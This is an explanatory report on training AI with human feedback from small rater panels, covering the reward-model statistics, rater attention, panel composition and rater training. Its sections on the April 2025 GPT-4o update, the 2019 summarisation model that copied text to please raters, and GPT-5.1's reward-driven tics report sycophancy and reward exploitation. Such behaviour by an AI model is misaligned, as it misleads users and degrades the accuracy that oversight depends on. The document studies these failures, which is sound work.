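# Training AI on feedback from a few human raters: procedure, evidence and statistical limits

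## How human ratings train a model, and how few people may supply them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models can at first only continue text. They are initially trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment, and at that stage they reproduce whatever is common in their sources, including harmful and useless material. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise directly, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score that training can increase.

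Raters are the people who judge a model's responses; companies also call them annotators, labelers or evaluators. A panel is the group of raters whose judgements a developer uses. An item is what a rater judges, either one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt, and a rating is one rater's judgement of one item. Panels have often been small, and sometimes a handful of their members have supplied most of the ratings.

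### From choices to a trained model

The method took its present form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of very short video clips. Its best-known application to a general language model is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it at OpenAI from GPT-3, which they first trained to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation gives a usable starting point, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons for moving on to comparisons. Ideal answers are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or caution there is rarely one correct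 answer to copy.

**Sampling.** The developer takes a prompt and has the current model produce two or more responses to it. OpenAI used between four and nine.

A rater picks the better of two responses or ranks a larger set. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since they all come from one person reading one prompt. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. At Anthropic, raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) instead chatted with the model and at each turn chose which of two replies to continue from.

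**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that gives a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A has a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so choices between pairs can determine only the differences between rewards.

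Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. If the rater did choose A, the penalty for this item is −ln 0.73, or 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over all the ratings. The 73 per cent could describe one rater who would choose A about 73 times in a hundred repetitions, or a hundred raters of whom 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The formula is the same in both cases. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities from their helpfulness reward model matched the observed choices very well, but noted that they predict what users will prefer only if the crowdworkers represent those users.

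**Optimising.** The language model now generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' judgement, the language model can drift towards responses that it overrates. Developers counter this with a charge for drifting. The quantity that training raises is

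r(response) − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability of the response under the model in training, p_start its probability under the model that came out of the imitation stage, and β the size of the charge. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, from its reward.

The developer then samples from the improved model and repeats the process. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Anthropic updated its models about once a week for around five weeks. Raters therefore have to stay available during training, which is easier to arrange with a few committed people than with a crowd.

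Many later projects use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which still relies on raters' choices but fits the language model to them in one stage, without a separate reward model.

### Counting ratings and counting people

Three numbers describe a set of ratings. R is the number of raters in the panel, N is the number of items, and K is the number of ratings each item receives. (In the InstructGPT paper, K is instead the number of responses that a contractor ranks.) The total number of ratings is N × K, regardless of R.

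Collecting two ratings for each of 5,000 items requires 10,000 ratings, which could come from five raters making 2,000 each or 5,000 raters making two each. Whether five raters are practical depends on how long each rating takes. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison, so one person could make 2,000 in about 1.7 to 2.8 hours. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered with references, reports about ten minutes per comparison. At that pace, 2,000 comparisons would take about 333 hours, or more than eight full working weeks.

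Standard training treats the two datasets alike because each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but doesn't identify the rater. Some designs do add a term for each rater. If five raters each label an equal share, one person's preference for short answers affects a fifth of the data. Neither the size of the dataset nor the ordinary penalty calculation reveals this.

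### Whose judgement the ratings stand for

Whether five raters are enough depends on the target, meaning whose judgement the ratings are supposed to represent. For example, a chatbot's reply to a question about persistent back pain could be rated for different targets. If the target is one person, the ratings should show whether that user finds the reply useful, and perhaps whether it is brief enough for them. If the target is a profession's standard, the ratings should show whether a competent doctor would accept the reply. If the target is a population, they should show what share of a defined group would prefer this reply to another.

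In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives the philosophical basis for separating these cases by asking why a developer should heed a rater. Coyne's first answer, called extension, is that raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule any rating they dislike. This fits the one-person target, since no relevant judgement is missing if that person does all the rating.

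The second answer is that a rating counts as evidence, because the rater is in a position to know something. This answer suits a professional standard. It implies that raters should have the relevant expertise, that a few specialists may be more useful than a large untrained crowd, and that disagreement suggests somebody has made a mistake.

The third is authority, where ratings count because the raters are a randomly chosen, representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority. Ratings can also serve as an opinion poll of a population, which Coyne classes as evidence, but a poll normally needs a representative sample too. In both cases, disagreement among raters may be what the developer ought to record.

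Real projects have seldom kept to one target. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of the contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases, and of the customers whose prompts they used. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right one. Coyne classes the project as extension and Anthropic's as evidence, since Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Coyne also criticizes the InstructGPT instructions for asking contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could take that as a question about company policy, their own opinion or the community's opinion, and adding raters would not remove the ambiguity.

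### How concentrated the early panels were

Four projects from 2017 to 2022 published enough detail to show who did the rating. They are old, but they are still the best public record.

| Project | Raters | Volume | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip (Christiano and colleagues) | The paper's own authors | 900 comparisons in under an hour | All from within the research team |
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | 56 contractors | 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations | Top 5 gave about half the data |
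| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 contractors | Reward-model data from about 33,000 prompts | One contractor per comparison in most cases |
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers from two platforms | About 162,000 comparisons | Roughly 20 people gave about 80% |

The backflip is the clearest example of success with very few raters. It would be hard to write a reward function for a one-legged robot's backflip, yet less than an hour of human choices taught the robot to flip, land upright and repeat. But anyone can recognise a backflip, so it hardly mattered who made the choices. It may matter more for a question like how cautious a medical answer should be. The paper also offers slight evidence that one person can directly affect training. When the same type of robot was learning an ordinary hopping task, its progress was irregular, and the researchers traced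 this to a single contractor who had departed from the usual rating schedule.

Five contractors supplied half of WebGPT's 27,757 demonstrations and comparisons, an average of nearly 2,800 each, while the other 51 averaged about 270. At the reported average times, each of the five would have worked roughly 500 hours. The published share covers demonstrations and comparisons together, so the five may have supplied more or less than half of the comparisons that trained the reward model.

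OpenAI kept the InstructGPT team of contractors small because close communication is easier with a few people working full-time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons. This may have been a more serious limitation than the size of the team, because a single rating doesn't show whether a second contractor would have chosen differently.

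Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent seems to come from when the company was deciding which crowdworkers to keep, so it may not hold for the finished dataset. If it did, each of the 20 workers would have made about 6,500 choices. These workers also wrote the messages the model replied to, so a prolific worker influenced which subjects came up as well as which replies were preferred. At OpenAI, most prompts came from customers.

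### What developers publish now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) found no information on the number of raters for recent models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. The study used ten questions to review the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The early projects that described their raters had panels of some 30 to 40 people. Disclosure had already declined by 2023, when Meta reported over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without giving the number of people who made them. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed only that it works with several data work platforms. It is unclear from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic reports whether the companies trained the models on human preference data at all.

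*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but several companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025). The indicators on human-generated data cover its main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. None of the published definitions covers the number of workers, so a company could score full marks without disclosing how many raters it used.

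Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, states that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Lambert writes that developers buy comparisons from specialist vendors, and that a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and provides about six weeks of deliveries. These buyers may know exactly how many ratings they paid for but have only a vague idea of R.

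AI feedback makes it even harder to apply the old figures to current models. Many developers now have a language model do some of the comparing, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown. In one common version, constitutional AI, the rating model applies written principles. Coyne observes that when the designers pick those principles, they bring in their own preferences. Fewer people's judgement could then shape a model than in any of the four early projects, even if there are millions of ratings.

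## Deciding whether a few deeply involved raters suit the job

Some developers use a small panel to save money, and others because they expect a few people who know the model well to notice problems that thousands of casual users would miss. Whether that expectation is right depends on how much thought the raters put into each rating and, above all, on what the model is being trained to do.

### What deep involvement consists of

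Deeply involved raters have used the model for a long time, so they can recognise a change from the previous version, or a habit that appears only over many conversations. They know how its developers intend it to behave, write down the reasons for their ratings, and can talk to the people who train the model. The expert testers in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) fit much of this description. They are experienced model designers who spend significant time with each new model before launch, and they know the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, very well. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks".

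Mass rating requires much less work from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries judged responses by their own opinions, without an external rubric. The median participant completed 26 conversations. ChatGPT users do even less when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give a sample of users a new version and compare that sample's reactions with those of users who have the old one.

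Written reasons help developers understand an expert's ratings, but for now they are a poor replacement for the ratings because a model may learn little from them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to explain their criteria. The researchers then edited a language model to imitate each expert, at first describing only the expert's background. When they added the stated criteria, the model matched the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine. Adding the experts' reasoning about example proposals also produced a worse match than background alone for seven experts. The experts wrote their explanations after the original scoring, so some may have been rationalising. The model was also small and dated from 2024, and a current model might use explanations better.

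### The case for one expert

Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on evaluating AI products, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) gives the examples of a psychologist for a mental health chatbot and a lawyer for legal document analysis. Having one judge avoids conflicting labels and endless debate. Husain also says that a company which thinks it needs five experts to judge a single interaction may have made its product too broad.

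The companion piece, hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, adds that an expert knows things about users that no rubric fully captures, and may discover some of their own standards only by looking at failures. If outsiders do the labelling, the people who see the failures can't fix them. Husain would rather have an expert study 100 varied records closely than have others label thousands superficially. But a multinational company may need raters from several cultures, and outsiders can handle mechanical tasks such as checking whether an email address is valid.

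Google's guidance for web developers also favors expert raters, but recommends three or more where possible. According to Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, thirty good labels from a specialist are "infinitely better" than 300 from non-specialists, but an automated judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases.

These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and neither site supports them with an experiment. Some evidence suggests that who does the rating matters on questions with a right answer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text meant one person or several. Students recruited locally were right 80.8 per cent of the time, against about 69 per cent for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English did no better than the rest, so self-declared expertise is weak evidence of skill.

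Husain and Google are also writing about evaluation, which may need only a few dozen or a few hundred labels. Training a reward model usually takes thousands of labels, which would occupy one expert for months at WebGPT's pace.

A more basic problem is that relying on a single expert hides disagreement within the profession. In the study by Lin and colleagues, nine experts judged the same kind of proposal on the same criteria. Before any adaptation, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34 per cent of the time, and as another only 2 per cent. A company that appoints one of these experts is therefore also choosing that expert's standard. That is acceptable if the company is entitled to set the standard, as in Coyne's "extension" model, where raters apply the designers' own judgement. It is harder to defend if the company tells its customers that the trained model meets the standard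 of a profession.

### What attention adds to a comparison

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical reason for preferring a few careful comparisons to many quick ones. Xing's version of the Bradley–Terry formula adds the rater's attention:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + a × Δ)))

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier a is attention. At 0 the rater's choice has nothing to do with Δ, and at 1, with b at 0, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. The term b is a lean towards A that takes no thought, for example because A is longer or sounds more confident. (Xing writes β for a and η for b.)

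If q is the probability that the rater picks A, and a and b are known, one comparison carries this much information about Δ:

information = a² × q × (1 − q)

When attention, a, is low, q stays close to one half unless b is large, so q × (1 − q) hardly changes and the information from each comparison grows with the square of a. Doubling attention from a low level therefore makes each comparison about four times as informative.

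Suppose b = 0 and A is better than B by Δ = 1, perhaps because B contains an error that takes some checking to find. Careful raters have an attention of 1, and hurried raters have an attention of 0.2.

| | Careful (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 73% | 55% |
| Information per comparison | 0.197 | 0.0099 |
| Independent votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks A | 11 | About 270 |

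One careful comparison carries about 20 times as much information as a hurried one, so careful rating yields more information per paid hour as long as each comparison takes less than 20 times as long. If a hurried comparison takes 30 seconds, a careful one can take up to ten minutes.

Extra votes cannot correct every error. A developer who sees hurried raters split 55 to 45 will infer a reward difference of 0.2, when the true difference is 1. Careful raters would split the same way over two responses that were only 0.2 apart. Xing calls the two cases "hard because hidden" and "hard because close", and proves that choices alone cannot distinguish them. If B is the more polished response, so that b is −0.5, careful raters still choose A 62 per cent of the time. Hurried raters choose it only 43 per cent of the time, so collecting more of their votes would make the developer more certain of the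 wrong answer.

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank options wrongly even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent, but A over C only 60 per cent because A's advantage over C is hard to see. If the three pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks B above A because B beat C by a much larger margin than A did.

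Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models' answers. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds of winning could not be explained by a single scale of quality. Chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is statistically significant, but Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause it, so it does not show that voters were inattentive.

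The argument favours attentive raters, but not necessarily a small number of them. A thousand people could each spend ten minutes on a comparison, while a tired expert could click through a queue. Using few raters has an advantage only if deeper involvement makes them more attentive, which Xing did not test. The model also assumes that Δ is the same for everyone. If people want different things from a chatbot, the developer will learn accurately what five attentive raters want, but not necessarily what other users want.

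### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented conflict between a few involved testers and a larger number of users took place at OpenAI, over an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on samples of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

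HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team was small, with roughly 14 researchers when OpenAI merged it into a larger one that August, according to TechBriefly (2025), which cited a staff memo seen by TechCrunch. A member of Model Behavior told the Times that the group found HH "off". It did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

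OpenAI had good scores on its standard tests and good results from users, but a group of testers was uneasy. It had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company decided to launch, beginning the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday.

Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a post-mortem published on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the reward based on users' clicks had probably made the problem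 worse.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a model is qualitative. It also planned to test for sycophancy and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model early and give direct feedback.

### How much the episode proves

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is a fair account of this launch, but weaker support for a general rule of trusting a few experts over many users.

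It is unclear how much the testers had diagnosed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so the channel may never have led to a formal objection. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify it as sycophancy, and the people deciding on the launch had little evidence to weigh against the numbers.

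One launch also can't show how often such testers are right. The case is famous because they were uneasy and the model failed. To calculate a success rate, OpenAI would also need to count the launches they disliked that went well and the launches they approved, whether those went well or badly. If the testers had doubts about half of the good updates and half of the bad ones, their doubts would not help predict failures, but they would still have had an even chance of being right in April. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but the post-mortem reports the testers' opinion only of this one.

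The version that OpenAI restored makes the record harder to interpret. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the late March update that OpenAI had just restored. Neither account mentions that the testers objected to that update, and if they approved it, they missed the same fault a month earlier.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) explains why measurable scores outweighed staff's vague doubts. Lambert estimates that a laboratory checks hundreds of signals before a release, and its researchers have built their careers on raising measurable scores. New models often seem odd in ways that staff find hard to pin down, so few would be released if every such doubt could stop a launch.

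A tester who can name the fault is in a much better position. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch. Staff later traced the habit mainly to a reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. This story too became public because the hunch was right, but it shows that one attentive person can raise a suspicion specific enough for someone else to check by counting.

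A larger A/B test in April would probably have given the same result, because people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated such answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly found that users gave an AI with an objective persona lower marks for respect, satisfaction and trust than they gave the ordinary version.

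Sycophancy may arise partly because the person being flattered also rates the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that it probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If so, developers could reduce it by having someone else judge the answer, with either a large or a small panel.

The public identified the problem within about two days and, unlike the people in the A/B test, described it in words. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so OpenAI could not have known from them how many users were unhappy. But from the many complaints people wrote freely, the company learned specifically what was wrong, which its data on clicks and return rates had obscured.

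### When the target is a population

When a product has hundreds of millions of users, its developer has a strong reason to treat them as the target population, and the experts' advantages matter much less. Knowing the developer's intentions doesn't tell a rater what a teacher in Nairobi wants from a chatbot. A panel of five can easily include nobody who holds a view that millions of people share. Members of an internal team may also share blind spots because they do the same work. Lambert suggests that laboratory staff misjudge ordinary users' experience because they use elaborate prompts and more advanced versions of the models.

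Specialists and the public can disagree sharply about literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people trained on leading creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages in which humans and AI models imitated well-known authors. Neither group knew whether a human or a model had written each passage. When the researchers only prompted the models, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference. The general readers preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

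Their reasons differed too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that lay judges often rewarded writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. That complaint is a mistake as a judgement of the imitation, but it is good evidence of what the reader enjoys.

A developer should therefore listen to the 28 when building a tool for novelists and to the 516 when building an app for casual readers, since averaging the groups would serve neither purpose well. The general readers also barely agreed with one another, so their overall preference is a poor guide to what any one of them would like. The gap between the groups can change, however. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the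 general readers by a wider margin.

OpenAI misjudged its user population in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users found the new model cold, and Fortune (2025) reported a comparison to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. In a post quoted by Business Today (2025), Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of the old model's qualities. TechRadar reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

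The lesson depends on OpenAI's goal. The company failed if it was trying to give users what they wanted, but some of GPT-5's coldness may have been an improvement if the goal was users' wellbeing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o for people in a mental health crisis, partly because it was less validating. A survey of preferences can't determine which goal a company should pursue.

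Asking the public can still show where insiders disagree with it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. An AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, which OpenAI staff wrote. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A small team could therefore do well on average and still be wrong about the subjects on which people most want a say.

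This exercise could reveal disagreements among a thousand raters, but OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The model that did the ranking had also trained on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement.

### What the laboratories say about their own small teams

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how staff decide on a model's character, and they give different reasons for how many people take part. Their accounts mostly concern the documents that set out intended behaviour, which can influence training more directly than ratings do. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A model can apply this constitution when it rates responses during training.

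Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality. Many teams contribute and consult outside experts, Askell says, but a lot of decisions "come up to me", and some go on to more senior people. Askell argues that this arrangement helps keep the model coherent. If many contributors each shaped their own area, the model could become "fractured", with different values in different subjects. Husain argues similarly for a single expert, but Askell applies the argument to a general-purpose product with users around the world.

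Rozenshtein objected that the constitution seemed very Western, with little about social harmony, for example. Askell replied that many values, such as honesty and respect, are widely shared. The aim is for Claude to resemble a well-liked traveller, whom people in many cultures consider good even when they disagree. Businesses can also adjust the model for local needs. A small team can reasonably set this aim, but only a broad sample of people from those cultures can show whether they like Claude.

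OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec and that anyone at the company may comment or propose changes. OpenAI's reason is that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences in mind. This is a good argument against relying on one person, but a weaker response to the concern about shared blind spots, since most of the people described work for the same company.

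OpenAI still looks for individual judgement when it hires. In an undated job notice, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, it asks for "strong taste for model behavior", including the ability to explain why one response feels thoughtful and another does not. The successful candidate will turn such judgements into tests, training data and rewards, a step that was missing in April 2025.

### Matching the panel to the target

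A developer can use a few involved raters to look for faults and define what the model should do, and a broad sample to check whether the people affected agree. For each target, the table gives a starting point and a reason to reconsider it.

| Target | Panel to start with | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's preferences | That person | Other people will also use the model |
| A company's own standard for a product | One expert with authority to set the standard and regular contact with the developers | The product covers several professions or cultures |
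| A profession's standard | Several qualified people, with enough time to check each item | They disagree for reasons that each can defend, so the developer must choose a standard or preserve the disagreement |
| What a population prefers | A large, representative sample giving its own opinions | The better response is hard to recognise without time or expertise |
| What is good for a population | A small expert panel to define the aim, and a broad sample to challenge it | Users and experts disagree, so the developer must decide openly whose judgement prevails |
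| Faults that nobody has yet named | A few attentive people who know the model well, plus written comments from many users | Someone names the fault, so the developer can write a test for it |

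## Choosing and preparing the raters

Once a developer has decided whose judgement it wants, it has to find people who can supply that judgement and teach them the task. In four papers from 2019 to 2022, OpenAI researchers explained how they did this. Chalkidis found that developers now publish little about how they select and train raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 academic papers on language processing and found that these papers also often omitted the raters' training, the method of settling disagreements and the level of agreement.

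### From paid trial to regular work

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using raters who chose the better of two summaries. Before hiring most of the raters, the researchers made many comparisons themselves. They also hired a few raters and discussed the cases where they differed before drafting instructions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, likewise recommend a small pilot. They advise asking whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, from unclear instructions or from a task that really depends on personal judgement. Researchers can fix mistakes and unclear instructions, but rewording the instructions won't remove real differences of judgement.

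Candidates for OpenAI's summarization project then completed a paid trial on a shared set of items. After some of their choices, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For WebGPT, the trial lasted a few hours, and Nakano and colleagues checked the work by hand. Both projects paid by the hour, which removes one reason to rush.

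InstructGPT had a more formal screening test because its raters would see sensitive material. Ouyang and colleagues looked at four things:

- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often they agreed about which responses were better
- how well the candidate answered delicate prompts
- which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge

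The approximate pass marks were 75 per cent for each kind of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI relied on self-assessment for the last item because it wanted a panel that could recognise offensive language about many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The next step is to give raters written instructions, though these can't cover every judgment. The summary raters received a list of six qualities, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. The researchers told them there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn this "through practice and feedback", so the raters learned part of the standard only from the researchers' corrections.

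The instructions given to raters can affect how the model behaves. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, for example, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Raters can learn a procedure as well as a standard from practice items. Stiennon's team had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. WebGPT's raters marked which claims in an answer were common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, and then made their overall choice. They did not have to research the facts independently, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Relying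 on references makes the task more consistent, but a false claim with a respectable-looking reference could pass.

Raters' training continues after they start the real work. In the summary project, 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could also ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours or discuss disputed items on a video call. OpenAI dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, to check whether the raters' standards were shifting. The raters' preference between these sources stayed roughly constant.

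### What the early projects found

OpenAI adopted this close contact after an earlier project went wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, hired raters through the company Scale AI and asked them to pick the best of four samples. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. Two of the authors agreed with each other on 62 per cent of items when judging which continuation of a story was most positive, and on 61 per cent when judging summaries. An author and a rater agreed on only 44 and 38 per cent. (The main text gives 38 and 46 per cent for authors and raters, but the appendix lists those as the rates between raters.)

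The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Yet the raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

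For quality control, Scale hid test items among the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test items were ones on which several trusted raters had agreed, so they could not catch a shortcut that those raters also took. Data collection was also continuous, so the reward model might already have trained on a poor rater's work by the time anyone noticed. WebGPT later used a questionnaire to ask its contractors directly what shortcuts they took.

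The later projects reported agreement on choices between two responses, where raters choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. Comparing these percentages with those from 2019 therefore requires a correction for chance.

| Two-way choices | Researchers with raters | Raters with each other | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries from one model (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% | Not given | 73% |
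| All reward-model training data (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 72% | Not given |
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | 74% | 73% | Not given |
| InstructGPT, screened raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | Not given | 72.6% | Not given |
| InstructGPT, unscreened raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | Not given | 77.3% | Not given |

In the first row, raters seem to agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The result still suggests that the raters had learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could, given that the researchers did not fully share one. On comparisons they had discussed with each other, the researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

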